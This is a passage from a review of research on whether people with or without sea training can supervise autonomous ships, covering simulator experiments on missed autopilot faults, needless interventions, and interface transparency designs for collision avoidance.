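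Both the autopilot and the heavy load significantly reduced situation awareness, and the students did worst with both. Their ability to predict declined most. Under autopilot they were also worse at counting nearby vessels, but slightly better at describing structures on the shore. They seem to have kept looking out of the window while paying less attention to the traffic.

This is a concern for using laypeople as supervisors, because a supervisor who cannot predict where the ships are heading will take control late. However, no navigators took part in the experiment, so it cannot show whether sea training protects against the effect. Müller-Plath and colleagues cite two of their own earlier studies in which students and professional officers did not differ systematically, and suggest that general laws of human-machine interaction explain this. They still recommend repeating the experiment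 with experienced navigators and a larger sample.

The students also had advantages over a supervisor ashore. They had only one ship to watch, they had a bridge view, and they could prepare for the questions, which were the same each time. Müller-Plath and colleagues therefore warn that situation awareness may be worse in real operation. The students never had to correct a mistake by the autopilot, so the experiment measured what they knew about the situation, not whether they would have acted in time.

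*Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019) is a Leiden University simulator study whose 13 participants all had maritime experience, so it cannot show how laypeople perform.

### Conference visitors steer through five encounters

*Citizens marine pilots* (Aracri, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in June 2023 in which the EU-funded MONUSEN project let visitors to a marine technology conference in Limerick steer a simulated boat past other vessels. After a briefing on the COLREGs, the players went through five encounters. They overtook a slower boat, met one head-on, met one crossing from the right, and then met one crossing from the left that failed to give way as the rules required. In the last encounter, they faced a head-on and a crossing vessel at once. Between 11 and 13 people produced valid results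 for each encounter.

Twenty people completed a survey. Half had not known about the COLREGs before the game, and only a fifth had known all the rules involved. Ten had never driven a boat, five drove one occasionally and four had more experience, including two at an advanced level. Many of them, but not all, were therefore laypeople. People who attend a marine technology conference may also be more comfortable with a simulator than the average job applicant.

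Aracri and colleagues compared each player's track with the path of a collision-avoidance algorithm that also tried to save fuel. They divided both tracks into the same number of points, n. If **p**ᵢ is the player's position at point i and **q**ᵢ is the algorithm's, the average deviation is

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ |**p**ᵢ − **q**ᵢ|² )

where RMSE stands for root mean square error. After scaling, the average was lowest when overtaking, at 0.15, and highest in the last encounter, at 0.28. A value close to 1 meant that the player had collided with the other vessel.

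This formula measures how closely players followed the algorithm's path, not how safely they steered. A cautious player who passes behind the other ship with twice the necessary room will score worse than one who stays close to the fuel-saving path. The formula also matches points by how far along the track they lie and does not account for when the player reached them. Two players on the same track would get the same score even if one arrived a minute later, when the other ship might be somewhere else.

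Aracri and colleagues told the players to follow the algorithm's path as closely as possible while using their own judgement about safety. A player who did well may therefore have been good at following a path, which requires less understanding than choosing one. The players were also steering continuously, so the exercise did not test whether they would notice a mistake after watching for a long time. No navigators played the game for comparison.

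The exercise shows that people can take part in simulated encounters after a short briefing on the rules. On average, the players rated the difficulty at 4.5 out of 10 and their own performance at 5.1, but individual ratings varied widely. Several complained that they could not see far enough to the side, which matters in a crossing because the other ship approaches from that direction. Someone trained at sea might compensate by checking the radar, but a newcomer may need a wider view or a prompt.

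Of the studies in the table, only the Norwegian ones compared people without sea training with navigators.

| Study | Participants | Task | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veitch and colleagues (2024) and Cheng and colleagues | 16 gamers and 16 navigators | Supervise one or three canal ferries and take control | No significant effect of experience; available time mattered most |
| Kaarstad and colleagues | Gamers and navigators | Supervise one or three ships on different displays | Higher workload with three ships; some designs especially hard for novices |
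| Müller-Plath and colleagues | 16 students without a boat licence | Sail a coaster from a simulated bridge, by hand and on autopilot | Autopilot and heavy workload each reduced situation awareness |
| Aracri and colleagues | 11 to 13 conference visitors per encounter, with mixed boating experience | Steer past other vessels after a briefing on the rules | Deviation from the algorithm's path was smallest when overtaking and largest with two vessels to avoid |
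| Dutta and Louis | 30 university students | Analyse encounters and name the rule and action | Students who trained adaptively scored significantly higher after practice than those who did not; nobody supervised a ship |

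## Whether supervisors notice when the system is wrong

Every incident in the canal experiment by Veitch and colleagues required a person to take control, so a supervisor who recognised a bad manoeuvre would score no better than one who took control whenever anything happened. Supervisors in a real remote operations centre have a harder task, because most of the manoeuvres their system proposes will be sound, and they have to let those go ahead while stopping the few that are not.

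### Missed errors and needless interventions

Researchers measure both sensitivity, the share of wrong manoeuvres that the supervisor stops in time, and specificity, the share of sound manoeuvres that the supervisor leaves alone.

Suppose a system proposes 20 manoeuvres, of which 4 are wrong and 16 are sound. The table compares three invented supervisors.

| Supervisor | Wrong manoeuvres stopped | Sound manoeuvres left alone | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct decisions overall |
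|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always intervenes | 4 of 4 | 0 of 16 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Never intervenes | 0 of 4 | 16 of 16 | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Judges each case | 3 of 4 | 12 of 16 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Sensitivity and the overall score are both poor guides to how well someone supervises. The supervisor who always intervenes has perfect sensitivity but is useless, because the ship gains nothing from its navigation system. The overall score is highest for the supervisor who never intervenes, even though all four wrong manoeuvres go ahead.

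Specificity matters more as the software improves. If one manoeuvre in a hundred is wrong and a supervisor has 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity, then out of 1,000 manoeuvres they will stop 9 of the 10 wrong ones and 99 of the 990 sound ones, which is eleven needless interventions for every useful one. In traffic, a needless turn by a cargo ship can confuse an officer on another vessel who was relying on the ship to hold its course.

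### Eight encounters on Storfjorden

A Norwegian team designed an experiment to test this double task. They chose eight difficult situations from 1,010 recorded ferry crossings of Storfjorden, in north-west Norway, and recreated them in a full bridge simulator. Seven participants each went through all eight in random order, making 56 runs in total.

*Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) describes what appears to be the same experiment. Participants were told that they were in a remote operations centre in charge of eight ships, and that they knew each ship's position but not the traffic around it. When a ship ran into difficulty, the system raised a flag and the participant went to that ship's simulated bridge. The ship was an 80-metre container feeder. A chart showed its original route and, as a dotted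 red line, the manoeuvre the system would begin in one to two minutes. Participants had that long to decide whether to let it go ahead.

The system was a mock-up. An experienced navigator had drawn the manoeuvres in advance and deliberately made four of the eight worse than they should have been. Three experts then independently judged whether each situation needed an intervention, and their verdict served as the right answer.

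Descriptions of the participants vary. The team's main report, from 2024, calls them "experienced deck officers" when describing the method and "second-year deck officers" when describing the experiment. Madsen and colleagues describe seven senior-year deck officer students with at least two years at sea. If that is right, the participants had sea experience but had not finished their training, so the results are better evidence about sea time than about certificates.

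The participants did well in simple traffic, where the reason for turning to starboard for a single crossing ship was fairly clear. Their judgement got worse as traffic became more complicated. In one scenario, all seven were right to intervene. In another, five of the seven intervened although the experts saw no need. A ferry in that scenario gave way to a larger cruise ship when the rules required it to hold its course, so anyone who expected it to follow the rules would have misread the situation. Two of the five needless interventions brought the ships dangerously close together. Interviews afterwards showed that the participants responsible had not noticed this and thought they had handled the encounter properly.

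Participants made the wrong decision in at least a quarter of the 56 runs, compared with the half expected from tossing a coin. Five people intervened needlessly in the same scenario. One participant intervened in seven of the eight scenarios, needlessly in three, and at least two of those three were other scenarios. There were therefore at least seven needless interventions in total. There were as many misses, so at least 14 decisions were wrong. Because the two kinds of error were equally common, sensitivity, specificity and the share of correct decisions happened to be identical, at no more than 75 per cent.

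Participants differed greatly in how often they intervened. One intervened seven times, in all four poor manoeuvres but also in three of the four acceptable ones (a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of 25 per cent). Another intervened only twice, so they caught at most half of the poor manoeuvres. An employer could not have told the two apart by their time at sea.

Several participants whose interventions were scored as needless agreed with the system's plan and took over to carry it out sooner, which is often good practice when giving way. The quickest intervention came 15 seconds after the alert. Madsen and colleagues write that none of the four poor manoeuvres would have caused a collision, which makes missing one less serious.

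More worryingly, the participants could not tell how well they were doing. Those who felt they understood the system's reasoning were no more accurate than the others. Two of the seven told Madsen and colleagues that none of the system's suggestions had been misleading, although half of the suggestions were sub-optimal. This is a problem for any centre where a monitor has to know when to call the navigator.

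The study had only seven participants and eight scenarios, so the exact percentages mean little. The participants had also never worked with such a system before. The alerts signalled when they had something to judge, as the pauses did in the drone test.

### An autopilot that drifts off course

Seafarers in the Norwegian survey wanted automation "monitored by people who can intervene when it fails", as one of them put it in Norwegian SciTech News. Researchers at Newcastle University have tested how well seafarers do this when nothing alerts them to the failure, using an ordinary autopilot and a fault that is easy to overlook.

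The autopilot gets the ship's heading from a gyrocompass. If the gyrocompass slowly drifts, the autopilot turns the ship to keep the reading constant, so the display shows the intended heading while the ship veers off course. The officer can still detect the fault from the magnetic compass, the second gyrocompass, the ship's wake or the changing positions of other vessels.

In *An Analytical Assessment of the Situational Awareness of Seafarers & Their Trust in Automated Systems* (Chan, Pazouki and Norman, 2020), 50 officers and cadets each kept watch alone in a simulator while filling in worksheets that imitated a watchkeeper's paperwork. Their ship sailed at 14 knots. Nine minutes into one 20-minute exercise, the gyrocompass began to drift 3 degrees a minute. An alarm sounded almost seven minutes later, when the ship was 20 degrees off its heading and, by a simple calculation, about a quarter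 of a nautical mile off its track. In another exercise, the rudder moved 7.5 degrees to one side, and the radar showed the ship turning.

| Group | People | Missed the rudder fault | Missed the gyrocompass fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second and third officers | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Cadets in phase 5 of training | 14 | 0 | 9 |
| Cadets in phase 1 | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| Phase 3 and academic cadets | 11 | 1 | 11 |

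Ninety per cent of the participants reacted to the rudder fault, but only 30 per cent reacted to the gyrocompass fault, and nearly half of those waited for the alarm. The participants could see the rudder fault on their instruments. The gyrocompass fault put the same false heading on the main displays, so they had to look for evidence elsewhere. A supervisor ashore faces the same difficulty when the navigation software fails to detect an object.

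Half of the officers noticed the drift, compared with 8 of the 36 cadets. This suggests that experience helps, but chance could explain the difference (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.09).

The Newcastle group later published a separate analysis of 14 officers and 14 final-phase cadets. It has the same 12 successes as the matching rows of the table and the same fastest time, 213 seconds, so it probably describes the same runs and should not count as a second experiment. It adds that nine of the 12 who succeeded had first done an exercise with many fire alarms, which may have made them more alert.

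### A five-minute video against years of service

*Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), also from Newcastle, compares the effects of training and rank. Its participants were 30 qualified officers, ten of them senior, and 30 cadets with at least 12 months at sea. Just before the exercise, half of each group watched a five-minute video about behaviour, which covered situation awareness, complacency and the tendency to trust automation too much. The other half watched one of the same length about technology, which covered autopilots, electronic charts and radar.

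The gyrocompass began to drift after 12.5 minutes, this time by only 1 degree a minute. An alarm sounded after 25 minutes, and the exercise ended after 30. Half of those who had seen the behaviour video recognised the fault, compared with a tenth of those who had seen the technology video. The published totals and percentages imply the following numbers, assuming that the figures for two of the groups were swapped in the text.

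| Recognised the fault, out of 15 | Video about behaviour | Video about technology |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified officers | 10 | 3 |
| Cadets | 5 | 0 |

Training and rank both made a difference, but training made a larger one. Participants who watched the video about behaviour had 15 successes, compared with 3 for those who watched the video about technology. Certified officers had 13 successes and cadets had 5. Cadets who had watched the behaviour video did about as well as officers who had watched the technology video.

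Everyone in the experiment had spent at least a year at sea, so the result does not show that a five-minute video can replace sea training. The video's warning against trusting automation also came close to telling participants what the exercise was about. They watched it immediately beforehand, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a week.

Every group in the 2025 experiment watched a video, so the one about technology may have made people less likely to notice the drift by making the autopilot seem more dependable. In the 2020 experiment, half of the officers noticed the drift without seeing any video. That is between the 67 and 20 per cent of officers who noticed it in the two 2025 groups, although the 2020 drift was three times as fast and should have been easier to spot.

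All 18 participants who recognised that something was wrong called the captain, but only eight switched the autopilot to the working gyrocompass, and only three completed the diagnosis. In a centre with a navigator on call, noticing the problem and calling might be enough if the ship had time to wait for help.

Participants afterwards answered a questionnaire about the ship's speed and heading, the traffic and the alarms. Those who had missed the fault scored slightly higher than those who had found it, but the difference was not significant. A person can evidently know a good deal about the situation without noticing a fault. This is a reason to be careful with experiments that measure only situation awareness, such as the one with students in Berlin.

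None of these analyses reports specificity, meaning how often participants correctly left the system alone when it was working. The 2020 experiment included an exercise with routine fire alarm tests but no navigational fault. The researchers could have counted needless interventions in that exercise, but they analysed reaction times to the two faults instead. We therefore don't know whether the participants who noticed the drift were better at judging when the autopilot was wrong or just quicker to distrust it.

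### Relying too much on the system

The Newcastle researchers attribute the missed faults to two kinds of over-reliance. One is automation complacency, which means watching a system less closely because it has been reliable, as when an officer never checks the magnetic compass. The other is automation bias, which means believing the system despite seeing evidence that it is wrong. An officer shows this bias by continuing to trust the autopilot after noticing that the magnetic compass disagrees with the gyrocompass.

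Accidents suggest that the problem also occurs at sea, not just in simulators. Chan and colleagues link complacency, along with fatigue and boredom, to the 2018 grounding of the cargo ship Priscilla on the Pentland Skerries off Scotland. They also mention the Ruyter, which grounded off Rathlin Island after someone had switched off the bridge watch alarm.

The cause is less clear from the experiments. Participants had paperwork to do, and in the 2025 exercise meaningless alarms sounded every five minutes. Someone who is busy with a worksheet and has learned to ignore alarms can miss a slow drift even if they don't particularly trust the autopilot. A supervisor with several ships and a radio may be in much the same position, but the remedy would then be fewer distractions rather than warnings about trusting the autopilot too much.

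Over-reliance is also hard to reproduce in a short experiment. On Storfjorden, half of the proposed manoeuvres were poor, yet the participants still rated the system's reliability at 61 per cent on average. Supervisors would trust a system far more if it went wrong only once in six months, and they would have almost no practice at catching its errors. More explanation on the screen may not prevent over-reliance. When Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) added it in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, they noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

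### Who decides what the right answer was

Judging eight situations in Storfjorden took three experts. A training centre with hundreds of exercises to mark might prefer software. *A Remote Operator's Ship Collision Avoidance Performance Evaluation Model* (2025) compares what a trainee remote operator does in each time interval with what a collision avoidance system would do in an equivalent situation. The trainees' decisions differed from the system's.

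That divergence does not show who was right, and neither does the scoring that Aracri and colleagues used for conference visitors. In steering practice, the comparison can still give an instructor something to discuss. It would be a poor test of supervision, because an operator who correctly overrode a bad manoeuvre would lose marks for disagreeing with the system.

The right decision can also change during an encounter. *遠隔操船における複数隻監視の基礎的研究* (a basic study of monitoring several ships in remote operation; Maehata, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) describes simulator experiments in which participants monitored one ship or several. In these experiments, safety depended both on participants' first decisions and on whether they reassessed those decisions as the traffic changed.

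This fits the Storfjorden scenario in which the ferry unexpectedly gave way. A supervisor could have been right about the ferry's duty at the start and wrong two minutes later. The experiment scored a single yes-or-no judgement, so it covered only part of the supervisor's work. A supervisor who approves a manoeuvre must keep checking that it is still a good one, and a supervisor who has taken over must be willing to admit if the takeover was a mistake.

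### What this says about certificates

Half of the qualified officers at Newcastle in 2020 did not notice that the gyrocompass was drifting, nor did 17 out of 30 in 2025. A certificate therefore does not guarantee that its holder will notice when an automatic system goes wrong. This weakens the argument that a remote operation centre is safe because a licensed navigator sits at every desk.

These experiments don't show that people without sea training would do equally well, because none of them tested members of the general public. The closest group was the phase 1 cadets in the 2020 experiment, and their results suggest that experience helps. Four of the eleven missed the rudder fault, which every officer caught. Chan and colleagues attributed this to the "non-seagoing cadets" being unfamiliar with the wheelhouse. A shore centre has different equipment, so the cadets' disadvantage might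 be smaller there. But the cadets had chosen a career at sea and begun training for it, so an office worker might do worse than they did.

Experienced officers think that sea time is necessary. In *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (Kato, 2026), 16 people worked in pairs in a Japanese simulator of a remote operations centre and then rated the skills that the job requires. All held a deck officer's certificate and had since spent at least a year at sea. They saw a lack of experience on board as a risk, and Kato concludes that sea experience is essential both for the operator who monitors and for the one who decides on manoeuvres. Kato also found, however, that the monitor's skills were mainly practical and suited to step-by-step training. The experiment recorded opinions and all its participants had a certificate, so it could not have shown that people without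 one can do the monitoring.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a trial in which five people, three of whom had never driven a boat, acted as captains of several simulated autonomous ferries. The system detected something unusual, a diver's flag on a buoy, and sent them to a control station to deal with it. They had to understand the warning, but because it was correct, the trial did not test whether people without boating experience notice when the system is wrong.

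*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study of robots on land, gives some reason to doubt that novices can supervise well. Experts, intermediates and novices watched a robot explore an area and intervened when they thought it necessary. The researchers then simulated what happened next. Robots covered significantly more ground after interventions by experts and intermediates than when left alone, but not after interventions by novices, some of whom made matters worse. In one of the four scenarios, the robot did better by itself than with human help. Exploring an area is a different task from avoiding ships, but the result shows that a group can intervene confidently without improving the outcome.

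### The missing experiment

A useful experiment would compare certified navigators with people without sea training, using the same shore-centre screens. Everyone would first learn the COLREGs and practise with the interface, because nobody proposes to employ supervisors with no instruction. Half of each group would also be trained, at least a week before the test, in how to supervise automation. The results could show whether the Newcastle effect lasts and whether it occurs in people who have never been to sea.

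In an experiment to test this, each participant would keep a long, mostly quiet watch. Nearly all of the system's manoeuvres would be sound, though some would look odd, such as holding course as the stand-on vessel while another ship approaches. The system would then make one serious error without raising an alarm. Half of the participants might see it plan a turn towards a sailing boat that it had missed, and the other half a turn across the bow of a ship it should give way to. The second error would test knowledge of the collision rules. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a laboratory study of a collision avoidance aid, uses only the rules for crossing ships. That makes an experiment easier to run, but a comparison with trained navigators should also include fishing vessels, fog and overtaking ships, because navigators may have an advantage in those situations.

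Experts would decide beforehand which manoeuvres need an intervention and by when. The researchers would report sensitivity and specificity for each group. They would also run every encounter forward with and without the participant's intervention, as in the robot study, to see whether it made the ships safer. Participants would explain why they took over, so that the researchers would not count someone who merely started a good turn early as having misjudged it.

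Such an experiment needs many people, because each person can be tested on only one serious error. Anyone who caught the first would no longer be surprised by a second. Suppose that half of each group would notice the error, and that researchers want to show that newcomers are at most 20 percentage points less likely to notice it than navigators. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing this, they would need nearly 80 people in each group. If each watch lasted two hours, that would take about 320 hours of simulator time in total.

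## How far an interface can replace navigational knowledge

A supervisor who has never been to sea might manage without a navigator's knowledge if the screen supplied it. Transparency is the usual term for how far an interface shows what the navigation system has detected, what it plans and why. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues organise this information by the steps the software takes to reach a decision: collecting sensor data, analysing them and selecting a manoeuvre. They would show the selected manoeuvre first, because a supervisor mainly needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and add the analysis and the sensor data as further layers.

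That order suits someone who can judge a plan at a glance. For a newcomer, it is more revealing to start with the raw picture of the crossing described earlier and add one layer at a time. Two ships at 12 knots will collide in 15 minutes, the other ship is 45 degrees off the starboard bow, and the system plans a 30-degree turn to starboard. The software has missed a small sailing boat without AIS that lies in the path of the turn.

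### Camera and chart

When the sensors first detect the other ship, it is 4.2 nautical miles away. If it is 150 metres long, it takes up about 25 pixels of a camera image that is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. Ten minutes later, at 1.4 miles, it takes up about 75. Throughout, it stays in the same place in the image because its bearing does not change. A navigator recognises this as the sign of a coming collision, but a newcomer may think the ship is harmless. The sailing boat is even harder to notice, because it covers only about 10 pixels if it is 10 metres long and a mile away.

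NTNU's 2025 teleoperation workstation starts from the camera view. *Foundation models on the bridge*, whose trials used the workstation, says it also explicitly shows the vessel's mode and who has control. Ocean Autonomy's *Situation awareness by design* reports that the team tested it on the ferry milliAmpere1 and concluded that remote operation depends on creating a sense of presence as well as transmitting data. Newcomers and captains both need to know who has control, but a sense of presence is more useful to someone who knows what to look for.

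A chart view shows both ships from above, with lines for their course and speed, so the operator doesn't have to guess the distance between them. The operator must still know where the symbols come from, because a chart that plots only AIS signals omits a sailing boat that isn't transmitting one, and the water there looks empty.

### Marked targets and the closest approach

The design by van de Merwe and colleagues marks the ship on a collision course in red and any other ship that matters to the manoeuvre in orange. Short codes give the type of vessel and encounter, and an indicator around the autonomous ship shows where it has room to manoeuvre. In a crossing, the other ship turns red, so an operator without maritime training no longer has to find the danger. They still have to remember that unmarked water may not be empty and that the software may misidentify a vessel. If it labels a trawler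 with its nets out as an ordinary motor vessel, the autonomous ship may hold course when it should give way.

The seven deck officer students in the Storfjorden experiment saw a planned route with hardly any explanation. On average, they rated their understanding of the system's reasoning at 59 per cent and their understanding of how it built its picture of the traffic at 40 per cent. All seven told Madsen and colleagues that the system should show this, and three wanted it to indicate which ships it had taken into account.

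An interface can also predict how close other ships will come. Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a decision support system from the equipment maker Wärtsilä, proposes a change of course or speed whenever it predicts that another ship will come closer than a set limit. It can also project the traffic forward to show how the manoeuvre would turn out. Swedish researchers tested it in a bridge simulator with 19 people: seven fourth-year master mariner students and twelve others, including serving officers, pilots and maritime teachers. They sailed in groups of three, one to a ship, through meeting, crossing and overtaking situations in calm weather and good visibility, with and without AIM.

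The researchers set the lower limit on the predicted distance between the ships at half a nautical mile. In the crossing, a starboard turn of about 14 degrees would meet it. The officer on the other ship may not notice so small a turn, and the COLREGs require the give-way vessel to take substantial action. An operator who sees only that the predicted distance is above the limit has to know that someone chose the limit, and that a manoeuvre can meet it and still be poor.

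The 1.1-mile gap after the planned turn also depends on the other ship holding its course and speed. If the other ship broke the rules by turning 30 degrees to port at the same moment, the two would collide after 11 minutes. A navigator who has seen other ships do the wrong thing will keep watching the other ship's bearing, whereas a newcomer may assume the 1.1-mile gap is guaranteed.

In interviews after the Swedish exercise, participants valued the play-ahead function most. They liked AIM when it agreed with their own plans, and one called it a "buddy". When its early suggestions clashed with those plans, they criticised the suggestions strongly and soon disregarded AIM. Comparing suggestions with one's own plan is a sensible way to use such a tool, but it requires having a plan. The participants thought that only proficient navigators should use AIM. The researchers relied on interviews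 and observation, so they did not establish whether AIM made navigation safer.

### The planned turn and the rule behind it

The system's planned track, a turn to starboard, crosses the other ship's course line on the chart. A 30-degree turn to port would also cross it. After the starboard turn, own ship crosses that line 11 minutes behind the other ship, and after the port turn it would cross 6 minutes ahead. A plain line on a chart does not show this difference in timing.

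People with sea experience misread such lines too. In one Storfjorden scenario, two ships approached from starboard, and participants thought the system meant to turn to port and pass ahead of both. The route actually passed behind the first ship, then turned to port to leave more room for the second. All seven participants asked for a way to fast-forward the situation. Van de Merwe and colleagues divide the planned track into six-minute steps, which also helps. With an animation or time marks, a newcomer can see that turning to port would take the ship ahead of the other one, but still needs to know why that is a bad idea.

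An interface can supply navigational knowledge by naming the rule behind a manoeuvre. Four of the seven students asked for this, and Zhang and colleagues recommend displays that trace a manoeuvre back to the COLREGs. In the crossing, the display could state that the other ship is to starboard, and that own ship must give way and should avoid passing ahead of it. Someone with a day's instruction could then recognise a planned turn to port as a mistake.

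The on-screen text is right only if the software classifies the encounter correctly. In fog, neither ship has a duty to hold its course, so the other ship may also turn or slow down, making the predicted passing distance of 1.1 miles less reliable. An operator who reads "crossing, give way" must know that this instruction depends on visibility, and must check the camera.

### Why this turn and not another

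People who ask for a reason often want to know why someone did one thing rather than another. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a display that answers this kind of question with what they call contrastive explanations. It works with software that tries out many combinations of course and speed and gives each a cost. The total cost φ of a manoeuvre τ is a sum of separate terms f, such as collision risk, breach of the COLREGs and departure from the planned course or speed:

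φ(τ) = Σ f(τ)

The software scores each manoeuvre as a sum of terms and chooses the one with the lowest total, τ*. To explain why it rejected an alternative τ′, it finds the term f for which f(τ′) − f(τ*) is largest and displays it in a form a navigator understands, such as a distance or a rule number.

The table applies this to the crossing. The distances are those calculated earlier, and the costs are invented.

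| Action | Closest distance (nautical miles) | Collision risk | Breach of rules | Departure from plan | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 30° to starboard (chosen) | 1.1 | 10 | 0 | 15 | 25 |
| Hold course and speed | 0 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 130 |
| Turn 30° to port | 1.1 | 10 | 40 | 15 | 65 |
| Slow to 6 knots | 1.3 | 8 | 0 | 30 | 38 |

The turn's main advantage over holding course is a lower collision risk, so the display would show the operator that turning leaves 1.1 miles of clearance instead of none. Compared with the port turn, the main advantage is that it complies better with the rules, so the display would name the rule that the port turn breaks. This would give newcomers knowledge they lack at the moment they need it.

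The comparison with slowing down is less helpful. It would show the operator that the turn avoids a large change of speed, but not that slowing down would leave 0.2 miles more room, because the method selects only the terms on which the chosen manoeuvre scores better. The alternatives also come from options the software has already scored, so its choice can never score worse overall. A navigator who wants more room, perhaps because the other ship is towing a barge, will think of slowing down without being prompted, but a newcomer sees only the three arguments for the plan.

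Jose and colleagues showed the display to four experienced mariners who held or had held a management-level deck officer's certificate. Each watched four videos of a small, fast boat meeting other vessels, with the option to pause and rewind, and decided whether to accept the system's manoeuvre. All four accepted it in the two encounters with a single ship, one of which was a crossing. When two ships approached head-on, three declined it and wanted instead to call the other vessels and agree on a manoeuvre that departs from the COLREGs. No explanation on the screen had suggested this, so they were drawing on their own experience.

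The mariners rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system, but were less sure that they contained enough information for making a decision. Their answers also suggested that the extra text added to their workload. One mariner paid little attention to the text in the first scenario because the drawn track was clear enough, while another thought the text could save time when there were several ships. Jose and colleagues conclude that explanations may work best on demand. This is a problem for newcomers, because people have to suspect that something is wrong before they ask for an explanation. Every run included explanations, so the study could not show whether they improved decisions.

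### Porathe's display and the stop button

Porathe, in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, proposed putting several of these layers on one screen, which opens when an alarm calls an operator back from other work. It should give an immediate picture of the situation, show how the system sees it and what it intends, and offer simple ways to intervene. The sketch in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* (Porathe, 2022) has a fixed layout, so that operators can learn where to look:

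- an icon of the other ship, showing its type, its size and the side it presents;
- a countdown to the moment when the system will act;
- symbols for wind, current, daylight and visibility, including whether the rule for restricted visibility applies;
- a short text with the problem, the rule and the planned action;
- a chart or camera view.

Porathe's 2021 example is a crossing like this one. A solid green line shows the system's turn behind the other ship, dashed green lines show other actions that follow the COLREGs, and yellow and red lines show actions that break them. The turn to port would be yellow or red. The operator can click any line to choose it, and if nobody responds, the system carries out its own plan. With such a screen, a person who has never read the COLREGs could pick a lawful manoeuvre.

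The operator may not need much ship-handling skill. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, doubts that fully manual control is realistic for operators who have long lost the skill. He suggests they instead set the ship's heading and speed or drag points on its route, with a joystick for emergencies. If he is right, former captains would eventually depend on the same aids as newcomers.

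The simplest aid is a button that stops the ship. In the crossing, stopping at once leaves a wide gap between the ships, but the gap shrinks with every minute of delay. An interface could calculate the gap and display it beside the button, so the operator would not have to guess whether stopping was still safe. It could also display the gap for a stand-on vessel that might stop in another ship's path. Porathe notes that stopping on the spot is not always best, even for a ship that has lost its link to shore. In a busy lane of the English Channel, such a ship should leave the lane first.

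Porathe developed the 2021 concept during the pandemic without user interviews or tests, and he presented the 2022 version as an early sketch for later testing. He says its main weakness is that if the system fails to detect a problem or misinterprets it, the screen will not open or will show the wrong information.

### What navigators do with more information

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested whether people understand more when a display shows them more information. In it, 34 navigators interpreted the information from a collision avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. The team had planned to vary half a dozen features of these situations, such as traffic density and nearby land. The displays had four levels of transparency, which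 differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, plans, reasoning and input data.

In a study by van de Merwe and colleagues, greater transparency improved navigators' situation awareness without raising their mental workload. But navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning. Complex traffic reduced situation awareness, raised workload and slowed navigators down at every level of transparency. The one exception was that greater transparency cancelled out the effect of complex traffic on how well navigators understood the system's reasoning. The researchers advise caution with such displays when time is short.

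These results fit the wider evidence. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments from several safety-critical fields and found transparency generally beneficial, though the effect varied with the task. The evidence from ships is more mixed. Madsen and colleagues later tested labels, diagrams and simulations on nautical students and licensed navigators. The participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next, but their situation awareness did not improve in every respect.

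Supervising also takes more than understanding a display. The 34 navigators had to interpret what the system showed them, but a person can interpret a wrong plan perfectly and still let it go ahead. Research on self-driving cars suggests how this could happen. Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf reviewed 25 studies in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust* and found that explanations significantly improved understanding wherever researchers had measured it, and generally raised trust, though not always significantly. More trust helps when the system is right, but when it is wrong, a persuasive explanation may worsen the over-reliance seen in the gyrocompass experiments.

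Designers have also asked navigators what to put on the screen. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the dissertation that contains the experiment with 34 navigators, based its list of necessary information on observations of and interviews with 11 other navigators. In *Remote Supervision of Autonomous Ships*, Braseth, Kaarstad and Høstmark (2023) drew their principles for display graphics from earlier simulator studies and a workshop with experienced navigators. The principles cover which information a supervisor needs, how to present it for quick understanding, and how graphics can help the supervisor look ahead. They are general, and Braseth and colleagues want further work to fit them to particular displays and situations. The review *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction* (2025) also found that research and practice lag behind the technology.

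A display based on navigators' needs may leave out information they take for granted. For example, the codes "GW" for give way and "HO" for head-on save space but confuse people without maritime training. This may partly explain why novices found some displays particularly hard in the experiment by Kaarstad and colleagues. A centre that hired novices could give them screens with full words and a reminder of what each duty involves, but it would have to test these operators to find out what they misunderstand.

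Better graphics also cannot make up for poor organisation. *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* (Hoem, Veitch and Vasstein, 2022) describes a workshop on a prototype ferry interface in which the system requests help from the operator. The group saw a need for explainable AI, but also found that procedures, an alarm philosophy and an emergency plan were missing. Without a procedure, a newcomer who understands the screen may still not know whether they are allowed to act.

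### When the display repeats the system's mistake

A good interface is most likely to replace navigational knowledge when the software has identified the traffic correctly. Much of what a navigator works out when vessels cross, such as how close they will pass, which must give way and which turns are lawful, follows from the vessels' positions and types. A computer can work this out faster and show the results to an operator without maritime training.

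But most of these layers use the same sensors and analysis as the system they explain. The table applies the layers to two faults in the crossing: the software misses the sailing boat, or it plans to turn 30 degrees to port.

| Layer | Would it expose the missed boat? | Would it expose the wrong turn? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera view | Yes, if the operator looks there and recognises a few pixels as a boat | No |
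| Chart with marked targets | Only if it also shows raw radar echoes and the boat produces one | No |
| Predicted closest approach | No | No, because it is 1.1 miles either way |
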